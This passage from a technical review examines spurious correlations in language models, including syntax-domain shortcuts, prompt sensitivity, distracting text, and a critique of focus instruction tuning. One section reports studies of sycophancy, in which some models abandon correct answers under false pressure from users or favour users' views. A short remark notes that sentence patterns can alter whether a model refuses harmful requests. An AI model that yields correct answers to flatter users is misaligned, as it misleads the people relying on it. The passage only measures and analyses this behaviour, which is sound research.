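The fine-tuned models seem to need fairly natural wording as well as the grammatical pattern. The random-word sentences follow the pattern exactly, but accuracy on them was at most 0.24 in the pair's own area. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that has linked syntax to subject should do well there on both antonyms and random words, and the fine-tuned models did well only on antonyms.

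It is also debatable whether the answers given with another area's template are always mistakes. Because the wording in these data is neutral, the template is almost the only indication of which relation to complete, which makes it close to being part of the instruction. In one error that Shaib and colleagues list, the model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "England" instead of the expected "London", though nothing in the sentence makes London the better answer. The experiment shows convincingly that models learn the link between template and relation, but it is less clear that this link overrides an instruction they would otherwise have understood.

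Memorisation may explain part of the models' success, but not all of it. Models that had memorised that Paris goes with France could give that answer whatever the sentence says, which would account for their success with antonyms. Shaib and colleagues reply that such models would do equally well with templates from any area, whereas accuracy fell sharply when the template changed. Memorised pairs may still play a part, since the models gave the expected answer 40% to 51% of the time even with the wrong template in its exact wording.

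### The same test on finished models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks and templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data. They could not know which templates a model had learned to associate with which texts, so they inferred this from its answers. If the model answered correctly with the exact template, they counted that combination of text and template as in-domain. Otherwise, they counted it as cross-domain. They then measured accuracy on the other variants. The table gives the results for synonyms on two tasks, judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (E-SNLI).

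| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

These drops are weaker evidence than those in the fine-tuned models. The cross-domain group consists of cases the model had already got wrong, and many of those answers would stay wrong after a few words were replaced with synonyms, whatever caused the original error. Some drop would therefore appear even if grammar played no part. The groups may also have been very small. Allowing for rounding, Llama-4-Maverick's Sentiment140 scores on the four variants are all multiples of one sixth in-domain and one ninth cross-domain, as they would be with six and nine examples. Of the four models, Shaib and colleagues could confirm that only OLMo-2-7B had trained on these tasks, and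 they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative.

They interpret Llama-4-Maverick's nearly constant accuracy on E-SNLI as a sign of memorisation. But a model that inferred the task from the premise and hypothesis and ignored an oddly worded instruction would produce much the same results.

Shaib and colleagues also found that learned sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

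### Prompt wording and option order

More capable models rely less on some cues but not others. Prompt wording and option order now make little difference to the strongest models on questions with clear answers, but irrelevant text and a user's opinion still affect models that are otherwise very accurate.

Instruction-tuned models of 2023 tended to do worse when instructions were worded in unfamiliar ways. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for tasks in two large benchmarks, and compared these with instructions the models had seen in training. The new wording lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points across five models. For Alpaca-7B on one group of classification tasks, accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. The loss did not shrink with model size in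 the Flan-T5 family, which ranged from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Averaged over seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task. The wrong instruction asked for the same output format, so the result agrees with Kung and Peng's finding that much of tuned models' performance comes from learning the form of the answer.

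Sensitivity to wording can become reliance on a spurious feature if certain wordings are correlated with certain answers in training, as they were in Shaib and colleagues' data.

In 2026, Ku found almost no sensitivity to wording, using three prompts that also differed in format. One asked for the answer, another cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method of reasoning, and the third required a single letter. No model's accuracy on the 1,037 questions differed significantly between the three prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%. Shuffling the answer options changed whether GPT-5 was right on only 0.5% of the questions, compared with 6.2% for QwQ-32B, the weakest of the six larger models. These models may have seen the questions in training, but they also did well on a 77-question test published after their training data ended.

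When scores are this close to 100%, a preference for one position is hard to detect. Questions without a clear answer are a better test, and the order of the options still matters on some of them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models from three leading developers policy choices in random order. In arms-control scenarios, the GPT model chose the option in one of the two positions 62% of the time and Claude did so 55% of the time, while Gemini had no detectable preference. None of the three had a detectable preference in scenarios about nuclear proliferation. The arms-control results fit the distinction between gap and push, since a small preference for a position can decide the answer when the options are otherwise nearly equal.

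### Irrelevant text

Adding an irrelevant passage tests whether a model can ignore part of its input. It does not test which correlation the model has learned, because the passage need not correlate with any particular answer.

For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The passage lowered the accuracy of 37 of 38 models, by 12.3 percentage points on average. Asking for an explanation improved accuracy overall but did not significantly reduce this loss. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

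Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection. The passage clearly misled the reasoning models, but it reduced their correct answers by 17%, compared with 31% for the models with no reasoning mode. Measuring the loss in percentage points instead tends to make weaker models look more robust, because they have fewer correct answers to lose. The relative losses are compatible with some protection, though the group without a reasoning mode contained only five models.

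Reasoning helped more in *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla with irrelevant details added. Standard models lost up to 40.7 percentage points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 but used about five times as many tokens.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger amounts of irrelevant material on 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with clean inputs, 70.8 with a random document added, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and 48.0 with a misleading text written to resemble the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with the misleading texts. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and the small model scored only 0.8 on one of the tool-use tasks. By the ordinary mean of the same scores, both models still dropped a lot, but the stronger one dropped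 less, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 80.2 to 57.0 (29%) and the small model from 48.5 to 26.8 (45%).

The effect of the misleading texts also varied widely between tasks. They lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics only from 87.7 to 83.2, but its score on one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0. These questions require a model to decide which texts to trust, and a misleading text resembles the evidence the model is supposed to use.

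### The user's opinion

Recent models make almost no errors on some simple tests of agreement with the user. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on whether they echo a user's opinion, withdraw an answer when the user objects, or accept a false premise. The rate of these errors was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. The paper attributes this to the tests having become too easy. With about 30 responses per combination, a true error rate of a few per cent could also easily result in 0%.

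Models still show the behaviour on harder tests. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up correct answers under false pressure from the user more often than GPT-4.1 did (18.0% against 13.0%). GPT-4.1 tended strongly to accept statements as true even before the pressure, which left it little room to agree more and may explain the difference. Across all six models in the study, however, this initial tendency was only weakly related to how often a model gave way, and the relation was far from statistically significant.

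Broader measures of agreement show no clear decline over time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people making a decision more considerations in favour of their view than against it. Models released since 2024 showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. One recent comparison does suggest a decline. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But the audit counts excessive praise, agreement and contrition, which a model can show without changing a correct answer.

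Yao and colleagues' comparison of 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training helps explain why different tests give different impressions. Every model tested after pre-training alone deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more when a claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source, so this kind of deference does not require preference training. Giving up an answer when the user objects in conversation was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

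Further training also made the models more confident in their initial answers. A suggestion in the prompt may then change fewer answers even if it shifts the log-odds as much as before. The same could happen as models become more capable, because it takes a larger shift to change the answer of a model that is more confident in the right one. The tests of closed models described here count answers or rate responses, so they cannot show whether a stronger model gives the user's opinion less weight or is just more confident in its initial answer.

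## How focus instruction tuning trains a model to use or ignore a named feature

Most prompts in these tests don't specify which feature the model should base its answer on. Lamb and colleagues' focus instruction tuning adds a sentence that names a feature to use or ignore, and trains the model to give the answer that follows from that sentence. An example user instruction on their project page is "Answer this question without using gender stereotypes". After training, a user can change the model's behaviour just by changing the sentence, whereas a steering vector must be computed separately for each behaviour.

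### Focus instructions and focus labels

A developer begins with a list of features for the task, one of which is the core feature C. For any features Fᵢ and Fⱼ on the list, the possible focus instructions are

{ ∅, focus(Fᵢ), ignore(Fⱼ), focus(Fᵢ) ∧ ignore(Fⱼ) },

where ∅ means that the prompt contains no focus instruction and ∧ joins two instructions into one.

The method also needs a label y_s for each value s of a spurious feature S. One of Lamb and colleagues' datasets consists of film reviews, with sentiment as the core feature and a keyword as the spurious one. The keyword "Bayesian" goes with positive sentiment and "Pineapple" with negative. For a review with true label y and keyword s, the focus label is

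y_focus = y_s, if the instruction says to focus on S,

y_focus = y, if it says to focus on C, to ignore S, or both, or if there is no focus instruction.

The invented review "It has the pace of a lecture on Bayesian statistics, and I left before the end" is negative, but its keyword is associated with the positive label. The wording in the table follows templates from slides by Lamb and colleagues.

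| Type | Possible wording | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (nothing added) | negative |
| focus(C) | Direct your attention solely to the sentiment. | negative |
| ignore(S) | Exclude the keyword from your evaluation. | negative |
| focus(C) ∧ ignore(S) | Base your prediction solely on the sentiment. Exclude the keyword. | negative |
| focus(S) | Direct your attention solely to the keyword. | positive |
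| focus(S) ∧ ignore(C) | Base your prediction solely on the keyword. Exclude the sentiment. | positive |

If the same review contained "Pineapple" instead, the target would be negative in every row, so the model could not learn from it when to switch features. It can learn this only from reviews whose keyword and sentiment indicate different labels.

The last two rows are essential to the method. Without them, every target would be the true label, and the training would amount to ordinary instruction tuning with extra text in the prompt. A model could then get a perfect score without using the focus instruction. For "ignore the keyword" to affect the model's answers, the developer also has to train it to answer from the keyword when instructed to.

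Focus instruction tuning raises a concern when the spurious feature is a social group, because the training data then include stereotyped answers as correct responses. BBQ is a hand-built set of questions that test for social bias. In one example, an old man is helping a more youthful man remember details of a party, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. The right answer from the context is "the more youthful man", but an instruction to focus on age changes the target to "the old man".

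The slides also list an instruction to ignore the context, with no feature named to use instead. If there is only one spurious feature, the natural target is the label associated with it, but if two spurious features suggest different labels, the instruction would have no definite answer. The slides' results charts have no row for this type of instruction.

### The loss and the algorithm

Lamb and colleagues take the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, replace the true label with the focus label and add the focus instruction to what the model is given:

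L(θ) = E[ −log p_θ(y_focus | I, I_focus, x) ].

Here θ denotes the trainable weights, and the average is over training examples and randomly chosen focus instructions. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for the review above, whatever the instruction. Its loss is 0.22 when it is told to use the keyword and 1.61 when it is told to ignore it. No single probability makes both losses small, so the model must change its prediction with the instruction to keep both low.

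One pass through the training data goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of examples, each with its task instruction I, input x, true label y and spurious value s.
2. For each example, draw a type of focus instruction at random, independently of the example. Choose one of ten phrasings for that type and fill in the names of the features.
3. If the instruction says to focus on S, look up y_s and make it the target. Otherwise keep y.
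4. Build the prompt from the task instruction, the focus instruction and the input.
5. Compute the loss on the target answer and average it over the batch.
6. Update the trainable weights to lower the loss, then take the next batch.

This procedure does not depend on a model's architecture. Apart from steps 2 and 3, it is standard instruction tuning, so a developer can reuse existing training code.

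### Why the two features must be independent in training

The random choice in step 2 doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to switch between features. If keyword and sentiment usually indicate the same label, the target is the same under almost every instruction, and a model can do well by always using just one of the two features.

The table shows how well three hypothetical models do that read both features perfectly. In it, 5% of examples have no focus instruction, as in Lamb and colleagues' setup. The equal split of 19% for each of the five other types is an assumption made here for the arithmetic. With these proportions, the instruction calls for the keyword's label in 38% of cases.

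| Model | Focus accuracy in training, predictivity 0.9 | Predictivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers from sentiment | 96.2% | 81% |
| Always answers from the keyword | 93.8% | 69% |
| Follows the instruction | 100% | 100% |

At a predictivity of 0.9, following the instruction gains less than four percentage points over always using sentiment. At 0.5, it gains 19.

Lamb and colleagues impose two conditions on their synthetic training data. The spurious feature S must be independent of the true label Y (S ⊥ Y), and the core feature C must be independent of the spurious label Y_S (C ⊥ Y_S), which is the label associated with the value of S. When the task is sentiment classification and the spurious feature is a keyword, the first condition prevents the model from using the keyword to guess the sentiment, and the second prevents it from using the sentiment to guess the label associated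 with the keyword.

To secure both, they set the predictivity of every spurious value to 1/N, where N is the number of labels. Given a value s, the label y_s then has a probability of 1/N. If the other N − 1 labels share the remainder equally, each has a probability of

(1 − 1/N) / (N − 1) = 1/N.

Every label is equally likely for each value of S, so S ⊥ Y. With more than two labels, fixing the rate of only one would not guarantee this independence. For example, with three labels, a third of government documents could be contradictions while half were neutral, and genre would still carry information about the label.

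For the second condition, Y_S depends only on S, so it too is independent of Y. When each value of the core feature corresponds to exactly one label, as "positive" and "negative" sentiment do, independence from Y is also independence from C. The argument would fail if the core feature included the strength of the sentiment. Suppose a dataset put "Bayesian" in all the scathing reviews and "Pineapple" in all the mildly negative ones, in equal numbers, and likewise put "Bayesian" in strong praise and "Pineapple" in mild praise. The predictivity would be exactly 1/2, but a model could predict the keyword from the strength of the sentiment. Assigning keywords at random within each label avoids this.

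The first condition also removes the incentive described by Matton and colleagues' formula. When a cue is equally common with both labels, its λ(s) is zero, and the cue does not help a model that has fitted the data perfectly, even on reviews whose sentiment is unclear. Because the algorithm draws focus instructions independently of the examples, this holds within each type of instruction, not only on average across them.

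The second condition probably matters more for genre than for keywords. A model can easily find "Bayesian" in a text, so it needs little other evidence when told to use that keyword. Judging whether a passage comes from a travel guide is harder, and if travel writing were usually paired with entailment in training, a model told to answer from genre could use the logical relation instead whenever the genre was unclear.

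With balanced data, ordinary instruction tuning also gives the model no reason to use the keyword. Measuring how much focus instructions improve robustness therefore requires a comparison with a model tuned on the same data without them. Unlike ordinary tuning on these data, focus instruction tuning teaches the model to associate "Bayesian" with "positive", through the examples that instruct it to use the keyword.

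Lamb and colleagues do not enforce the two conditions in their BBQ training data. If the correct answers there match the stereotype more or less often than chance, a model told to use the context can still improve its accuracy by using age or gender. The format also gives some help to a model told to focus on age. One of the three options in the example above is "Cannot answer", which is never the stereotyped answer, so the model can rule it out without considering anyone's age. High focus accuracy on BBQ is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the model separates the two features than the same accuracy on the synthetic data would be.

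### Practical settings

Lamb and colleagues train with LoRA, whose low-rank update turns a weight matrix W into

W + (α/r)·BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a low rank r keeps the number of trainable weights small. With r = 16 and α = 32, twice the product BA is added to the original weights. The researchers apply these updates to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Query matrices help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and value matrices determine what information it takes from them. Based on its matrix dimensions, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model has about 6.8 million trainable weights under this setup, just under 0.1% of the total.

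The 5% of examples with no focus instruction teach the model how to answer an ordinary prompt. If every training example named a feature, the model would not be trained on ordinary prompts, and it might apply the keyword association to them. The share is small, but the target in these examples is always the true label, as it is for three of the five other types.

The ten phrasings for each type keep the model from depending on one fixed string, but they do not ensure that it understands the feature's name. With one core and one spurious feature, a focus instruction specifies only whether to answer from the keyword. A model can learn to sort the phrasings into two groups without connecting the word "keyword" to anything in the review beyond the two words it has seen in training. BBQ is more demanding because its questions involve several social attributes.

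At test time, Lamb and colleagues restrict the output to the permitted labels and search for the most probable one with four beams, so the decoder keeps the four most probable partial answers at each step. The restriction prevents formatting errors from affecting focus accuracy. Such errors can be large, as Kung and Peng found with the untuned T5. The restriction also hides some behaviour that a user would see, because a model that would otherwise have refused or hedged must still produce a label.

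### Conditional fine-tuning and SteerLM

Two earlier methods also put a controlling text before the training examples, for different purposes. In *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on medical textbooks, adding a sentence before each document to identify its source as a medical textbook. They computed no loss on this sentence and left it out when using the model. The sentence is meant to make the medical topic predictable, so that training doesn't teach the model to expect medicine everywhere. Replacing the sentence with a random identifier kept the model's loss on general web text about as stable, because the model learned to associate the identifier with medicine.

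In focus instruction tuning, by contrast, the added text stays in the prompt at test time, and the model has to use its content, since a random identifier could not indicate which of two labels to give. But the result of Zhang and colleagues is still a reason to include examples with no focus instruction. If what a model learns can depend on whether an arbitrary string is present, what it learns about sentiment may also depend on whether a focus instruction is present.

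SteerLM trains a language model to condition its responses on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness, the examples given in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024). According to *HelpSteer* (2023), which applies the method to Llama 2, a prediction model first annotates pairs of prompts and responses with attribute values, and the language model then trains on the responses conditioned on those values. A user can thus ask for a funnier answer, but the attributes do not specify which evidence in the input the model should use. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method does not explicitly enforce the requested attributes. Focus instruction tuning has an easier task because each prompt has exactly one correct label, so the model's answer can be checked.

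Methods also differ in the form of the instruction. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses two forms as baselines, in two versions of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the same 361,018 conversations. One version received a list of attributes and their levels before each question, in the style of SteerLM, and the other received a written instruction describing the concept that had shaped the reply. Focus instructions are also written, so a user can name a feature that was not listed during training, although the model may not use or ignore it correctly.

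### What a developer must supply

The algorithm requires a spurious value s for each example and a label y_s for each value. Someone therefore has to suspect and name the feature, detect its value in every training example, and decide which label that value suggests.

In the experiments, all of this information was available from the start. The researchers chose the keywords, MNLI records the genre of each pair, and BBQ identifies the social groups in its questions. A developer working with customer emails or medical notes would seldom have this information. The label y_s may be the hardest part to supply. If a feature clearly correlates with the labels, the developer can use the label that most often accompanies each value. For length or politeness, which vary by degree, the developer would first have to divide the scale into values, and some of these may not correlate with any particular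 label.

Lamb and colleagues reply that annotation can be partial or automated. Partial annotation works with this loss because some targets can be determined without knowing s. The target is the true label when there is no instruction, or when the instruction is to use the core feature or ignore the spurious one. Under the equal split assumed above, only 38% of the examples would need an annotation to determine their target.

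The independence conditions also apply to the unannotated examples, but a developer cannot balance a feature without knowing its value. Suppose half of the reviews are annotated and balanced, while the keyword has a predictivity of 0.9 in the other half. If the developer mixes the two halves for the instructions whose target is the true label, the keyword's predictivity under those instructions is 0.7. λ is then log(7/3), about 0.85, and the model can lower its training loss by using the keyword even when instructed to ignore it. The developer could avoid this by training only on the annotated half, but would lose half the data.

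Many features could plausibly be labelled automatically. A text search finds keywords, and a classifier trained on a small annotated sample could label genre. SteerLM already trains a predictor on human annotations and uses it to label response attributes in further datasets. In *HelpSteer*, the predictor was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

Annotation errors do more harm when they depend on the true label. Random errors give wrong targets to some examples that call for the spurious feature but leave the other targets unchanged. But if an automatic annotator judges a review's register partly from its tone, its mistakes will tend to agree with the sentiment. Suppose the data are balanced with two labels, and the annotator makes such a mistake on a fifth of the examples in which the two features disagree. The annotated spurious label then matches the true label 60% of the time instead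 of 50%, which violates the second condition even though the underlying data satisfy it. The experiments took their feature values from the datasets themselves, so the results do not show how much error of either kind the method tolerates.

Automation also helps least with the first requirement, knowing which feature to name. A tool can search training data for properties that correlate with the labels, but someone still has to decide which of them are spurious. Bell and Wang's survey suggests that this decision depends on the shifts the developer expects. A feature nobody has noticed gets no focus instruction in training, so if a user later names it in a prompt, the model has to rely on what it learned from other features and from pre-training.

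## Whether focus instruction tuning restores accuracy under shift

Lamb and colleagues conclude that focus instruction tuning makes models more robust by strengthening the signal from the core feature and weakening spurious ones. They tested it on three datasets: SS, the film reviews with inserted keywords; SMNLI, their sample of MNLI in which genre is the spurious feature; and BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The SMNLI results clearly show that a trained model can follow focus instructions. They are much weaker evidence that the instructions improve accuracy under shift, because ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data does as well or better.

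### Accuracy on the logical relation

The researchers used Mistral, Llama and Vicuna, a chat model derived from an earlier Llama. They tuned one version of each model with focus instructions and another with true labels and no focus instructions. The table gives average accuracy on SMNLI when the test prompt includes an instruction to focus on the logical relation.

| Model | Focus instruction tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
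|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Llama | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| Vicuna | 0.807 | 0.890 |

The accuracy of the focus-tuned Mistral and Llama barely changed with predictivity, so both models were robust to this correlation shift. If either had followed genre on even a tenth of the examples, its accuracy would have been about 8 percentage points lower at a predictivity of 0.1 than at 0.9.

But the focus instructions can't explain the models' robustness, since ordinary fine-tuning gave the same accuracy for Mistral and higher accuracy for the other two. A better explanation is that both methods used balanced training data, in which genre doesn't help predict the label.

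Practice on the task is enough to explain the gain that focus instruction tuning appears to give over the original model. Before any further tuning, Mistral's accuracy on SMNLI without a focus instruction was 0.742, about 13 points lower than after focus instruction tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.890 with the same kind of prompt. Adding the instruction to focus on the logical relation didn't help the ordinarily tuned model, which scored 0.875 with it.

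It is unclear why Vicuna lost 8.3 points. Focus instruction tuning requires a model to learn two ways of answering and switch between them. Under the equal split of instruction types assumed earlier, only 62% of the training examples have the true label as their target, so the model gets less practice at inference. But the same was true for Mistral, which lost nothing.

Steady accuracy across these test sets also doesn't guarantee that a model compares the premise with the hypothesis. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI, an older inference dataset. The model was 89.4% accurate when given both sentences. A version given only the hypothesis was 61.6% accurate, while always giving one label would score about 33%. The wording of the hypotheses therefore reveals many of the answers. This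 doesn't prove that a model given both sentences relies on such wording, and the figures may differ for MNLI. But balancing genre does not remove these cues. If their link to the labels is the same in all four test sets, a model could rely on them and still appear robust.

### Answering from genre on request

Focus instruction tuning clearly adds steerability. When prompted to answer from genre, the focus-tuned Mistral gave the label paired with the genre 96.3% of the time. The ordinarily tuned version did so 33.4% of the time and apparently kept answering from the logical relation.

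The table supports this explanation. It shows how often a model that always answers from the logical relation would give the genre's label, first if it makes no mistakes and then if it is right 88% of the time and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two labels.

| Test set | Always right | Right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity 0.9 | 90.0% | 79.8% |
| Balanced (1/3) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
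| Predictivity 0.1 | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Flipped, 0.9 | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| Average | 34.6% | 34.4% |
| Standard deviation | 33.7 points | 27.7 points |

The ordinarily tuned Mistral's average and its standard deviation of 27.5 points are both very close to the last column.

Testing whether a model follows instructions requires both its accuracy on the true label and its accuracy on the genre's label, because a model that always used genre would also score high when told to answer from genre. A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answer to an example either way, and that answer can match both labels only when they are the same. The labels agree on 34.6% of examples, averaged over the four test sets, so such a model's two accuracies can add up to at most 1.346. They add up to 1.838 (0.875 + 0.963) for the focus-tuned Mistral and 1.209 for the ordinarily tuned version.

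The focus-tuned model's score of 0.963 also means it can't often have used the logical relation when told to use genre. Even if this caused all its errors, it happened on less than 6% of the examples.

The ordinarily tuned model had never learned which label went with which genre, so a fairer comparison would state the pairing in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer "contradiction" for government documents. If it could then follow the request, much of the 63-point difference would come from knowing the pairing rather than from a greater ability to switch features.

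### Inserted keywords and social stereotypes

On SS, a model only has to find a word in the review to answer from the spurious feature, so the dataset mainly tests whether the model switches features when told to. Because there are only two labels, a low predictivity also reverses the correlation between the word and the label. At a predictivity of 0.1, 90% of the reviews containing "Bayesian" are negative, so a model that always treats the word as positive is right on only 10% of them.

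Llama's baseline on SS is hard to interpret because it scored exactly 0.500 before further tuning. The model most likely gave every review the same label, and the cause may be the prompt format or the restriction to permitted labels. A model that does this scores exactly 0.5 whenever half of the target labels are positive, whereas random guessing would give about 0.5 with some variation. Its accuracy would also be the same at every level of predictivity, so it would look perfectly stable under shift.

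If so, an improvement over this baseline is weak evidence of steering. Much of the improvement could come from learning to use both labels in the required format, as in Kung and Peng's experiments, where tuning raised scores mainly by teaching the model which answers were permitted. The ordinarily tuned model is again the better comparison because it has also learned the format.

BBQ comes closer to testing whether the method can repair a model, since models may have learned the stereotypes in pre-training. Lamb and colleagues conclude that their method reduces social bias by suppressing demographic attributes. But their training examples also teach the model to take the right answer from the context, as ordinary fine-tuning would, so an improvement over the original model would not show that naming an attribute to ignore caused it. Showing this would require comparing the focus-tuned model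 with a model trained on the same questions with only the right answers. One could also test the focus-tuned model with and without the instruction to ignore the attribute.

The limit on the sum of the two accuracies also applies to BBQ, but it depends on how often the right answer is also the stereotyped one. If the two matched on half of the questions, a model that ignored the instruction and always answered from the context could score 100% when told to use the context and 50% when told to answer from age or gender, for a sum of 1.5. This overlap matters more on BBQ than on SMNLI because the researchers did not enforce the independence conditions in their BBQ training data.

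### Instructions without focus training

Before further tuning, Mistral scored 0.716 on SMNLI when told to ignore genre and 0.742 with no focus instruction, so the instruction did not help. This is a weak test of whether such instructions can help a model that has not been trained on them, because Mistral had not learned the pairing between genres and labels. It may not have relied on genre, in which case the instruction could only distract it or make no difference.

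Warnings have worked better for models that process images as well as text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) told three such models that an image might contain spurious features and asked them to describe these features, then answer without relying on them. The table gives accuracy without the warning, then with it.

| Model | Images in the spurious group | Images in the non-spurious group |
|---|---|---|
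| GPT-4o | 42.9% → 58.1% | 80.5% → 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 29.8% → 52.5% | 69.6% → 69.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.8% → 56.9% | 70.2% → 72.2% |

The warning raised accuracy on the difficult images by 15 to 23 points and made little difference on the others. Asking the models to reason step by step without the warning gave no significant improvement. Even with the warning, all three models remained at least 15 points less accurate on the spurious group. The paper concludes that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem in general.

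The two results are compatible. The image models made many errors that a warning could correct, and they could write down the misleading feature before answering. Lamb and colleagues restricted the output to the permitted labels, so their models could not do this. Mistral might have benefited from a similar prompt if it had first learned to rely on genre.

### Comparison with a debiasing method

If the aim is only to make a model robust, there are methods designed for that purpose. Lamb and colleagues compare theirs with one of them, product of experts. This method trains a main model together with a second model that can use only the spurious feature, and multiplies their predictions:

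p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) · p_spurious(y | s).

The loss applies to the product, so the main model only has to learn what the spurious feature cannot predict. The developer discards the second model at test time.

The formula from Matton and colleagues shows why this can work. In the earlier example, the text's content gives the positive label a probability of 0.3, and the text contains a cue found in 90% of positive and 10% of negative training examples. The product should learn odds of 27:7 for the positive label. If the two labels are equally common, the second model learns odds of 9:1 from the cue alone. Dividing 27:7 by 9:1 leaves the main model with odds of 3:7, equivalent to the probability of 0.3 that the content justifies. This cancellation requires the formula's assumptions to hold and the second model to learn exactly the right odds.

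On balanced data, however, the spurious feature does not predict the label, so the second model gives every label the same probability. Multiplying by its prediction then changes nothing, and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. A comparison can therefore test the debiasing only if the spurious feature is predictive in the training data.

Lamb and colleagues point out that, besides debiasing, they want users to be able to choose which feature the model uses. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the method by robustness alone. A product of experts has no mechanism for following an instruction to use genre, so it could not do what the focus-tuned Mistral did on SMNLI. But a developer who never needs the model to answer from genre has little reason to prefer focus instruction tuning, because on SMNLI ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data was at least as accurate and did not require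 a label for each genre.

For steerability, activation steering would be the more natural comparison, but the experiments do not include it. The researchers criticise existing steering techniques because developers often add them after training instead of building them into the model. This difference doesn't show which method steers more accurately. To test that, one could compute a steering vector from examples in which Mistral answers from genre and examples in which it answers from the logical relation, then add it to the ordinarily tuned model. If the vector made the model answer from genre nearly as often as focus instruction tuning does, the advantage of focus instruction tuning would be convenience, since the user could switch features with a sentence.

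### Whether the tuned models keep their general abilities

Lamb and colleagues use MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, to check whether steering damages a model's other abilities. They report that performance is preserved, but the scores are near 30%, and random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

When scores are this low, similar results before and after tuning do not rule out substantial damage. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 30% means it knows the answers to about 7% of the questions. Forgetting half of those answers would lower the score by only 2.5 points.

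The low scores may come from how the researchers ran the test, such as the prompt format or how they extracted answers, rather than from a lack of knowledge. A setup in which the original model scores well above chance would be more informative.

### Steering a model trained on correlated data

In a summary for general readers, Lamb and colleagues write that focus instructions can help correct biases from training. The experiments on SS and SMNLI do not test this, because the balanced training data should not create a bias. They show that a model can learn to use a spurious feature on request and, at least on SMNLI, remain robust when told to use the core feature. To test whether focus instructions correct a bias, an experiment would have to start with a model that already relies on the spurious feature.

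One could fine-tune Mistral on SMNLI with true labels and a genre predictivity of 0.9. Suppose that it then follows genre on 20% of the examples and is right 88% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy would be 88% on the test set with the same predictivity, 77% on the balanced set, 72% at a predictivity of 0.1 and 71% on the flipped set. The researchers could then compare three ways of correcting it:

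1. Add an instruction to ignore genre at test time, with no further training.
2. Tune the model with focus instructions on balanced data, then give it the same instruction.
3. Tune the model on the same balanced examples with true labels only.

The first would show whether an instruction is enough. The second would have to restore more accuracy than the third to show that focus training helps repair the model, since balanced examples may correct the reliance on spurious features without any focus instructions.

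A harder test would apply focus instruction tuning directly to the correlated data, where the model could lower its loss by using genre even when told to ignore it. Developers are more likely to face this situation because they often can't balance a feature across all their data.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies with a strong correlation (p = 0.95), which lowered average AUROC on the reversed test set from 0.76 to 0.27 when the models trained on all tokens and to 0.38 when they trained on answers alone. Fine-tuning the original models on balanced data instead raised it to about 0.94 in both cases. The training data thus made a very large difference without any steering. Because the balanced models had never learned the strong correlation, this shows how to prevent the problem but not how to repair it. The researchers also did not test a plain instruction to ignore gender.

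Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the missing one in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the pattern easier to learn. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores.

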